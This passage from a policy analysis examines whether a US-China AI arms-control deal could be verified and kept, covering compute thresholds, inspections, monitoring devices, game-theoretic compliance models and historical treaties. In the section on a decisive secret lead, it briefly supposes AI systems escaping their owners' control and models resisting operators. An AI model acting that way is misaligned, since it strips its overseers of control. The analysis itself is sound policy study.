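Chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, the run needs about 45 MW. That is more than four times the satellite limit, so if all the chips were in one place, a rival would probably find the building, but it would not know what the chips were doing. The table shows how the calculation changes for other 90-day runs.

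| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations at one site | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations, spread over ten sites | 3,200 per site | 4.5 MW per site |
| Same model, with methods that need a tenth of the operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 | 1,900 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty | 320 | 0.45 MW |

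Satellites might therefore miss a site large enough to train China's Kimi K2.5, and would have little chance of finding a breach of MIRI's cap. Detection gets harder every year as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed half as many operations each year for the same result, a run that takes 45 MW today would need less than 10 MW in a little over two years. More efficient chips would shorten that time. A treaty could lower its cap in response, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites.

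Spreading a training run over many sites makes each site harder to see, but the developer still needs 32,000 chips in total, so chip accounting could detect a run that satellites miss. The accounting would have to be accurate, because 32,000 is only about 3% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China. The sites would also have to exchange data, which can slow training. Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that developers will be able to do this with little loss, which would mean that rules must also cover small data centres.

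If all the sites are declared, inspectors can use random checks. Suppose a developer splits a forbidden run into 1,000 pieces, and inspectors examine 1% of all computing jobs, chosen at random. If they would recognise any piece they examined, the chance of missing all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Random checks don't help find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as violations require less computing, finding hidden sites will become impossible before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does.

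### Inspections

Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips, identify their types and confirm that the site is switched off when it is supposed to be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical visits as established but invasive. It also considers video inspections and walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. These are slightly less established and slightly less invasive.

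The two governments could try these methods before agreeing on a limit. Washington could require them for chips it allows Chinese companies to buy, which would show both sides how the checks work in practice.

Even a physical visit doesn't show what the chips are computing, but inspectors would see how the operator arranges and connects them, which competitors would like to know. If inspectors could also interrupt the work or examine computer memory, they might learn much more than the treaty required.

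Simpler rules would reduce what inspectors need to see. Harack and colleagues discuss restricting how chips can be connected, so that training a very large model becomes slow and expensive. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code. But the restriction would also hamper permitted work, and it would have to change whenever the treaty's limit changed.

### Devices on chips and networks

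To verify the size of a training run, inspectors need a record of the computation, which the chips could keep. According to Ansari, H100s already have counters that track their operations, but these are meant for debugging and would be easy to tamper with. Secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become common.

The United States and China would also each worry that the other's chips, if fitted with monitoring devices, could spy on their users or shut themselves down. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

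Separate devices avoid some of this, because both governments could build them together from older, simpler chips. One scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. A device on the data centre's network calculates a short code from all the data that passes through it. Any change to the data would change the code, but nobody can work out the data from the code.
2. The other government receives only the codes.
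3. Later, the developer takes the original data and software to a neutral data centre, which both governments have inspected and neither can spy on. Computers there recalculate the codes to confirm that the developer has brought the right material.
4. The neutral data centre repeats parts of the training, runs any tests the treaty requires, and reports only whether the developer complied.

Power meters would help catch work that the developer left out of its declaration. If the 32,000-chip site declared a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations but its chips had been busy for all 90 days, four-fifths of its capacity would be unaccounted for. The developer would have to show that it used the rest for something permitted, such as serving customers.

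These devices are not ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install some of them after as little as several months of focused work, although they say the network scheme needs more research. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around devices on chips and networks until researchers make substantial progress. A later paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust. It doesn't address undeclared data centres, and others would still have to use the recordings to check whether the developer had complied.

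### Reports by staff

A large secret training project would need engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues list three methods that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The first two need no new technology, so the governments could start them quickly. Each country's intelligence agencies are presumably already watching the other's AI projects.

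Staff could reveal a hidden site or a false declaration that no device would detect, but they could also reveal almost any other secret their employer has. Governments could limit that risk by restricting what staff may report and to whom. It is unclear how well reporting programmes would work, because their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project would probably face prosecution, and so would an American who revealed a classified one. A lack of reports from staff would therefore be weak evidence that a country was complying.

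### Human control of weapons

The military promises that the United States and China have discussed are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues consider four ways a government might show that an AI-enabled weapon follows agreed rules.

To show that a weapon is not fully autonomous, a government could let inspectors confirm that the weapon's AI has no access to the firing mechanism. The inspection would probably reveal other details of the weapon, and a remote AI system might still send the order to fire. The government could instead show that the weapon's computer is too weak for full autonomy, but it could replace the computer later.

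A third approach is to test the AI model and prove that the weapon runs the same model. But armies update their software often, and one update after the inspection could invalidate the result. The last approach is for the weapon to keep a sealed log, which a neutral body would examine after the fighting. This might work for some weapons, but the logs could be very large, and a government at war would be reluctant to hand them over.

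None of these methods would fully verify the pledge that Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans should be "involved" in military decisions. A log might record that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer thought about the machine's recommendation or had time to reject it. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is also hard to verify, because foreigners would need access to nuclear command systems, which are among each country's best-kept secrets. Both promises therefore depend mainly on each government's interest in not letting a machine start a war.

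### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that rivals often can't agree on limits because inspections reveal too much. Inspections must be thorough enough to detect cheating, but they must not reveal information that would make the inspecting side better off attacking or building up its own forces than keeping the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

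Their model gives the first condition precisely. In a simplified form that ignores the discounting of future benefits, cheating doesn't pay if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − c

Here p is the chance that a round of cheating succeeds, d is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is what the cheat loses when the deal ends. G is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after being caught, and c is the cost of trying.

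In an invented example, a secret project costs 2 and has a 10% chance of producing a decisive AI system, G is 100, and S is 40. The right-hand side is then 8, so the other side needs to detect at least 11% of unsuccessful attempts. If faster AI progress doubles the chance of success to 20%, the required detection rate rises to 31%. Inspections would then have to become more thorough at the same time as both governments had more secrets to protect.

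Coe and Vaynman support the argument with several cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

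The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and any place, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later suggested stationing inspectors at only one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

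Domestic politics may matter as well as secrecy. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

### American and Chinese data centres

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, large data centres resemble the battleships of the 1920s because they are big, slow to build and visible to rivals. The computing inside is more like the aircraft industry, where factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production. This suggests that the two governments could limit the number of large sites without much inspection, but would need more inspection to limit what each site does.

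American data centres contain model weights, training methods and customers' data. Chinese inspectors who copied the weights of a leading model could wipe out much of the American lead in a day. American officials would also want to protect any classified work at the same sites.

Inspections pose a different problem for China, similar to the one Britain faced between the wars. They might reveal that Chinese companies had fewer advanced chips than people believed, or that some had obtained chips in breach of American export controls. Washington could use either finding to tighten the controls. A list of Chinese data centres and their power supplies would also help anyone planning the kind of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

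China would probably give up more secrecy than the United States under inspections, because much about American data centres is already public in building permits and company documents. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the more open United States favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. But the United States has more to lose from theft, since it has the better models.

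### Checks that protect secrets

Harack and colleagues accept that the trade-off exists but think engineers can greatly reduce it. Their neutral data centre would show whether a country was complying with the treaty and reveal little else, as the sensor did for missiles. They also suggest letting developers reveal their data only after an agreed delay, when it would be less sensitive. Armed forces might put some chips in sealed containers that report how the chips are used, then move the containers to secret locations. Governments could make inspections safer by keeping AI data centres away from military equipment.

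Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reveals only whether a state is complying. They warn that both sides would have to trust it, which is difficult when the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq. A neutral data centre would face the same suspicion, and intelligence agencies would want to break into it because it would hold secrets from both countries' leading developers. Ansari argues that the devices need only reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspectors' seals do, not prevent it. That may be enough for detecting violations, but it would do little to help a developer whose model had already been stolen.

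Privacy-preserving checks would help most at declared sites, where the main question is what the chips are doing, but would do little to find hidden sites. To find those, the two governments would still depend on satellites, chip records, staff and spies, which work best when the forbidden activity is large. A limit on sites of tens of megawatts would therefore be the most practical first step, since each side could check much of it from outside. It would still allow a great deal of AI development, including training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's. A cap as low as MIRI's would need almost complete chip accounting and access to many small buildings, the kind of inspection Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to refuse.

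## Whether both sides would keep to a deal over time

Even if inspectors caught one government breaking an AI deal, no court could make it stop. The International Court of Justice can rule only on disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. Each government would keep to the deal as long as it expected to lose more by breaking it than by complying.

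### When keeping the deal pays

Game theorists study such promises as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times. In each period, a government either respects the agreed limits or secretly exceeds them. It receives R per period while both governments comply, T while it cheats undetected, and P once the deal has collapsed, where T > R > P. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the government values the next period's payoff compared with this period's.

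Suppose the other government discovers a breach after L periods and then gives up the deal for good. Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T for the first L periods and P in every later one, which is worth [T(1 − dᴸ) + P × dᴸ]/(1 − d). Compliance therefore pays if

dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other side needs six periods to discover a breach, the left-hand side is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and the deal holds. If it needs seven, the left-hand side is about 0.48, and a government gains more by cheating than by complying. With three-month periods, the other side therefore has a year and a half to discover a breach.

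These payoffs are invented, but they show how the delay in catching a cheat that a deal can tolerate depends on the two sides' patience. With d = 0.95, the deal would hold with a delay of up to thirteen periods, but with d = 0.8, only three. This condition limits how late inspectors can catch a cheat, whereas Coe and Vaynman's condition for arms control concerns how likely they must be to catch one at all.

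The threat to abandon the deal also has to be believable. Once a breach is discovered, both governments might do better to forgive it and start again, but a government that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

### If a short secret lead could be decisive

The condition assumes that a government that cheats suffers once its rival finds out. It might not suffer if it had already built an AI system powerful enough to dominate that rival. Suppose a secret project has some chance of producing such a system before anyone discovers the project, and that the system is worth 10 per period to its owner. The other payoffs stay the same.

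| Delay before discovery | Highest chance of success at which compliance still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 20% |
| 3 periods | 14% |
| 6 periods | 3% |

Even a 3% chance of a decisive lead makes cheating about as attractive as complying, so a delay that was tolerable before is now barely tolerable. A longer delay also gives the secret project more time to succeed. If success within six periods were likely, the deal would not hold at any realistic level of patience.

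The calculation changes if both governments believe that such a system might escape its owner's control. If each puts the chance of escape at 30% and the resulting loss to the owner at 20 per period, the decisive system is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. This is the same as an ordinary collapse of the deal, so the deal again survives a detection delay of six periods. If the governments thought the danger was greater, they could tolerate even slower detection.

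But a government might trust its own engineers more than its rival's. If it put its own risk at 5%, the system would still be worth 8.5 to it. And a government that feared losing control might race anyway if it thought its rival was less worried. Trump's public remarks would not reassure Beijing on this point. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Sharing evidence of models that resist their operators could therefore help a deal last by reducing the temptation to cheat where inspectors cannot look.

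### When one side expects to grow stronger

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, asks why states fight when a settlement would have left both better off. One reason it gives is the commitment problem. A state that is becoming stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. Its rival, expecting this, may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

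This could stop an AI deal. Suppose the United States and China divide benefits worth 100 now and another 100 later. The United States is strong enough to secure 70 now, but China will be able to demand 50 later, once it has caught up. The United States could instead hold China back with export controls, which would reduce each country's benefits by 5 in each stage.

| Outcome | United States | China |
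|---|---|---|
| Today's division lasts | 70 + 70 = 140 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| China catches up and demands more | 70 + 50 = 120 | 30 + 50 = 80 |
| The United States holds China back | 65 + 65 = 130 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| China concedes more at the start | 85 + 50 = 135 | 15 + 50 = 65 |

Both countries would prefer today's division to controls that hold China back. But the United States expects China to renegotiate, which would leave the United States with 120, so it chooses the controls and gets 130. China gets 50, less than the 60 it would gladly have promised to accept.

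China could solve the problem by conceding more at the start, for instance by opening its data centres to inspectors before Washington relaxed any controls. But if the United States expected to receive less than 30 later, even getting the entire first 100 would not match the 130 it gets from the controls.

Fearon also discussed concessions that make the other side stronger in the next negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that further demands would follow. The United States would face a similar problem if it offered China advanced chips. China wants them more than anything else in return for restraint, but they would also help it catch up.

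In Fearon's standard case, both sides agree about which of them is rising. But many people in China expect to catch up, while many in Washington expect to stay ahead, so each side can believe that its relative position will improve. China's lag of four to nine months is short enough to support either expectation. Both governments would then see a freeze at today's levels as a bad deal. Chinese officials would think it stopped them just before they caught up, and American officials would think it gave away a lead that would have grown.

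Confidence in the American lead may nonetheless help to start talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that it gives Trump more leeway to approve them, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Chan also called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The two views are consistent if confidence removes Washington's fear of talking but gives it no reason to accept limits.

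A deal could reduce the commitment problem by having both countries promise not to build systems above an agreed level of danger, rather than setting a fixed ratio between the two countries. The promise would then be the same whichever country was ahead. China would still have to believe that American companies would stop at that level, even though they would probably reach it first.

### How both governments have kept earlier promises

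| Agreement or talks | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US–China accord on commercial cyber-espionage, 2015 | Intrusions fell, then American officials accused China of breaking it |
| Phase One trade deal, 2020 | China bought about 58% of what it had promised for 2020–21 |
| US–China nuclear arms talks | One round in November 2023, then China suspended them in July 2024 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The United States left in May 2018 |
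| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), 1987 | The United States left in August 2019 |

The cyber-espionage accord is the closest precedent for a deal that could be broken in secret, since stealing files, like training a model, happens on computers that outsiders cannot see. Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. The American security company FireEye counted more than 60 successful intrusions a month by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten a month by spring 2016.

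Much of that fall came before the accord. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers in 2014, Xi was reorganising his armed forces, and Washington had threatened sanctions shortly before the two presidents met. By late 2018, during the first trade war, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the accord allowed. The episode suggests that Beijing will restrain itself while it fears a penalty, but may stop doing so during a wider dispute. The accord had no inspections, so it is weaker evidence of how China would behave under a deal that included them.

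Under Phase One, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought about 58% of the total commitment, and so none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic cut travel, and Boeing's best-selling aircraft was grounded for much of the period, so the shortfall doesn't prove bad faith. More worryingly for an AI deal, the United States did not use the agreement's penalty procedure, even though the breach was public. A cap on training would be easier to keep in one respect, because a government can order its companies to stop but cannot easily make them find a use for more imports.

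China suspended the nuclear arms talks to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. This broke no promise, because the talks had not produced any. Beijing could easily do the same to the AI Dialogue, which is also a series of meetings that either side can cancel. But the Lima statement followed four months later, so the suspension did not prevent an understanding between leaders.

Chinese negotiators have reason to doubt American promises too. China was a party to the Iran nuclear deal, which Trump left, restoring American sanctions, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, above the agreed maximum of 3.67%. The deal was a political commitment, so a new president could drop it without asking Congress. The United States might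 suffer more from leaving an AI deal with China, since China has far more economic power than Iran.

The INF treaty was binding, had the Senate's consent and led the two sides to destroy 2,692 missiles, but a president still left it, using a clause that required six months' notice. The United States withdrew after accusing Russia for five years of breaking the treaty, so this is weaker evidence of American unreliability than the Iran case. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build missiles that the United States could not. A two-country AI deal would be open to the same complaint if a third country approached the frontier.

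### Small steps, review dates and penalties

Negotiators can make cheating less tempting by splitting a large deal into small exchanges. If each step reduced T from 5 to 3.5 in the first example, the deal would hold with a detection delay of fifteen periods instead of six. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They did this without a treaty, but they also arranged no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its part.

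Each side has to recognise when the other's step is a reply to its own. On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of a ban on selling certain minerals to the United States, a day after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, as chief executive. A Chinese airline then ordered 50 Boeing jets. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing might have announced the extension early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was not rewarding Huang's return. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which quotes both men, found no evidence that the events were connected. If specialists cannot tell whether a concession is a reply, officials in the other capital may not be able to either, so the governments would do better to announce their steps in pairs.

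Review dates help with the commitment problem, because they let the parties change the terms as the balance between them shifts. Their effect depends largely on whether the agreement stays in force when the parties fail to agree on changes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at first ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent and kept a review conference every five years, so the treaty now stays in force even if a conference fails. An agreement that expires unless both sides renew it is more fragile, because either side can demand concessions at each deadline in return for renewing it.

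An automatic penalty could solve the problem with Phase One, when nobody punished a visible breach. The Iran deal included one. Any participant could complain to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no single country could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Iran did not go back to the deal's limits.

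An AI deal could use a similar rule. If one government refused to admit inspectors to a declared data centre, the other could immediately resume training to the same extent. The trigger would have to be something both sides could see, because automatic penalties are dangerous when the evidence is uncertain. If false alarms occurred in 5% of periods and each one ended the deal, the deal would last twenty periods on average. Temporary and proportionate penalties would be safer.

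In its latest tariff threat, on 25 November, the Trump administration proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, rising to 40% if trade talks collapse. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* reports that the government has not said exactly what would trigger the higher rate. An unnamed official said it could apply if China failed to comply with the 2025 trade deal. Beijing therefore can't be sure which actions would avoid the higher rate.

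### Dependence on Trump and Xi

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A deal that depends on the two leaders could fail when either leaves office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and if both governments expected the deal to end then, neither would have much to lose by cheating in the last months. Each might then cheat earlier, before the other did. An agreement is more stable when neither side knows when it will end.

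The incident channel has so far depended more on individual officials than on institutions. Reuters' sources said in mid-November that it was not yet operational and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If Bessent left office, the United States would lose much of that contact.

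A good relationship between the presidents does not determine what their governments do. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, ran departments that had helped draft the new chip rules. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing understood that American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubted that summits would substantially change relations between the two countries.

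Trade officials have begun to build a channel that depends less on the two presidents. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Ng reports that the board's working group on agriculture was due to meet for the first time soon afterwards. A similar board for AI could have permanent staff and fixed meeting dates, so that meetings would go ahead unless someone decided to cancel them. It would still need the presidents' support for now, but after two years of working together, officials would have working arrangements to hand to their successors.

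### Trade links and the truce to 10 January 2027

Linking an AI deal to trade gives each side more to lose from a breach. If the collapse of the deal also meant higher tariffs and lost access to minerals, P might fall from 1 to 0 in the first example, and the deal would survive a longer delay. But a trade dispute, over soybeans for example, could then end the AI deal too. The table below adds a 10% chance in each period that an outside dispute ends the whole arrangement.

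| Case | Longest detection delay the deal survives |
|---|---|
| No link to trade | 6 periods |
| Link that makes collapse more costly | 8 periods |
| Outside disputes may end the deal, with no added cost | 3 periods |
| Link with both effects | 4 periods |

On these numbers, linking AI cooperation to trade does more harm than good. The link would help if trade relations were calm, or if the governments agreed that an AI breach could trigger trade penalties but a trade dispute could not suspend AI cooperation.

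The September summit dealt with both AI and trade. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists the AI communication plans among its results, along with more time for the trade truce and talks on cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Trump and Xi reached the truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The United States reduced tariffs, and China paused additional controls on exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics.

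In September 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng extended the trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Washington had first considered an extension of three to six months, and Beijing wanted a longer one, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*. Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

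The truce has survived repeated restrictions from both sides. On 5 August China barred its companies from dealing with seven American organisations and tightened controls on drones bound for the United States. *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) describes these measures as a response to a series of American restrictions. The US chip rules followed in November. At the end of that month, China announced that exporters of advanced humanoid robots would need licences from 29 December, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*.

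China's commerce ministry said the chip rules violated the two presidents' understandings, but China left the truce in place. Zhao described this as keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch". China first imposed its minerals ban in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls, which shows how that switch might work. The ban's suspension now runs to 27 January, 17 days after the truce ends. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had extended the suspension without abolishing the controls. China never suspended its ban on sales to American military users.

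Washington's proposed 20% tariff stays within the limit that the two leaders agreed, according to The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*. Public comments are due by 5 January and the hearing starts on 25 January, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026), so the tariff will probably not take effect before the truce expires. Both governments would therefore negotiate in early January with new penalties prepared but not yet in force.

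Some observers expect the two sides to settle. In World Journal's *中前首席談判代表：中美1月貿易會談 將開啟新篇章*, Zhu Guangyao, a former Chinese vice finance minister who took part in earlier trade negotiations, predicted gradual progress. Another short extension would not show whether the AI talks could survive a trade war. Even if they did survive one, that might be only because they had not yet required either government to give up anything valuable.

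A breakdown in trade relations would give better evidence of how risky it is to link AI talks to trade. If Beijing cancelled the next round of the AI Dialogue in response to tariffs, it would be repeating what it did with the nuclear talks in 2024, and negotiators would have good reason to move AI away from the trade officials. If the two sides kept exchanging test messages on the incident channel while tariffs rose, linking AI to trade would look much less dangerous. Washington or Beijing might also offer a trade concession for a specific AI commitment, such as lower tariffs in return for joint testing. Neither had publicly done so by early December.

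## Obstacles to a deal in Beijing

Even if trade relations stayed calm, Chinese leaders would have reasons to refuse limits on AI. They fear that limits would lock in an American lead, and they have built their economic and military plans around AI.

### Limits as a way to keep China behind

A country that is behind loses more from a freeze than the leader does. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over dangerous atomic work everywhere. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, refused, and tested one three years later. Beijing reacted similarly in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud and exploded its first bomb the next year.

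China signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, about two months after its last test. It had carried out 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so it did not wait to match the American total. It had probably finished the tests it most wanted. The precedent suggests that Beijing can accept a limit while it is behind, but only once it thinks it has enough.

American safety proposals often come with measures to hold China back. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The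 state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). The day after the essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

The Chinese reading is partly fair, since a slowdown on Amodei's terms would end with China behind. But he also wanted China's cooperation, and he does not speak for the US government. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" two days after the essay appeared. The chip controls are government policy, however, so Chinese officials can connect American talk of safety with containment without misreading anyone.

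Beijing also distrusts American concessions. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) attributed Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips partly to a fear of creating new security weaknesses. It also expected Chinese leaders to offer little in return for a change in Trump's language on Taiwan, because they doubted the change would last. They would have the same doubt about chips offered in return for limits on AI.

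Chinese scholars have been calmer than the state press. After the May summit, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that cooperation on AI remained promising, and that the meeting mattered because it could lead to a shared understanding of bottom lines and a lasting dialogue. But its analysis began with export controls on chips.

### Whether a smaller gap makes China more willing

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks China is too close behind the United States in AI to accept any meaningful limit, which would take away its chance to catch up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he put China's lag at eight months and argued that Beijing believes it can close the gap. In his view, Chinese leaders therefore worry more about falling further behind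 than about terrorists with a dangerous model, and they use safety talks to seek technology.

McGuire's main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where he says the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chips. The complaints are on record, but his contrast is too sharp, because the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries. He also cites strategists in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They believe concessions to the United States in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

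He would respond by tightening export controls until the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months. He estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms, and thinks it keeps up by smuggling chips, renting others and copying models. If those routes were closed, Beijing would have more to fear from American AI than to gain from racing, and might welcome even modest limits on both sides.

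That could work, but it might also convince Chinese leaders that talks were another part of containment. Cold War history supports both possibilities. McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow signed their hotline and test ban agreements within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union was still well behind in nuclear weapons. But neither agreement limited the number of weapons. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

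Others expect a smaller gap to make agreement easier. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) argues that when rivals are close, neither can risk letting the other turn frontier AI into a weapon without some shared understanding of red lines. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state called in 2025 for binding red lines on AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders who want foreign customers have a commercial incentive to show that they share such concerns.

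China's response to Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find software weaknesses on its own, fits McGuire's view better. Fear of a rival's model can lead a government to build its own as easily as to negotiate. Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, concluded that China needed its own version of Mythos.

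Part of the disagreement disappears once the terms of a deal are specified. If China is near the frontier, it has good reason to want warnings about escaped agents, and exchanging them would not slow its progress as a cap on training would. This is consistent with what Beijing had accepted by early December. According to VOA, McGuire himself thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow.

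### Five-year plan, provinces and companies

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, sets China's economic priorities through 2030. In its recommendations for the plan, the party's Central Committee called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of applying AI in industry and to take extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. The State Council had already launched the AI Plus Initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

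These targets depend more on using AI widely than on training the largest models, so a cap on the biggest training runs would not prevent China from meeting them. Beijing would find it harder to accept a limit on the number of chips, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it. A rule that slowed the use of agents would also be harder to accept. Beijing couldn't easily give up the drive for its own advanced chips either, because it regards them as protection against American pressure.

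Provincial governments have their own stake in AI development. Since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres towards eight regional hubs, including poorer places such as Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which hope for investment and tax revenue. Other provinces have founded research institutions, such as Zhejiang's laboratory for intelligent computing. So many provinces chased the same industries that Xi asked in July 2025 whether every one of them needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Many of these governments would lose out under a treaty like MIRI's, which would move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored facilities. They don't make foreign policy, but Beijing would depend on their officials to find and report the chips.

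Chinese companies would probably welcome a deal that brought them American chips and resist one that stopped them releasing models. Beijing can overrule them more easily than Washington can overrule American companies. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Company interests can influence what the leadership decides, but they are less of an obstacle once it has decided.

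### The army's plans and its secrecy

China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare, in which AI shapes how armies fight, was on the horizon. At the party congress in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. By 2024 the PLA was building AI into air defence systems and using language models to influence opinion abroad, according to *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), an article published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

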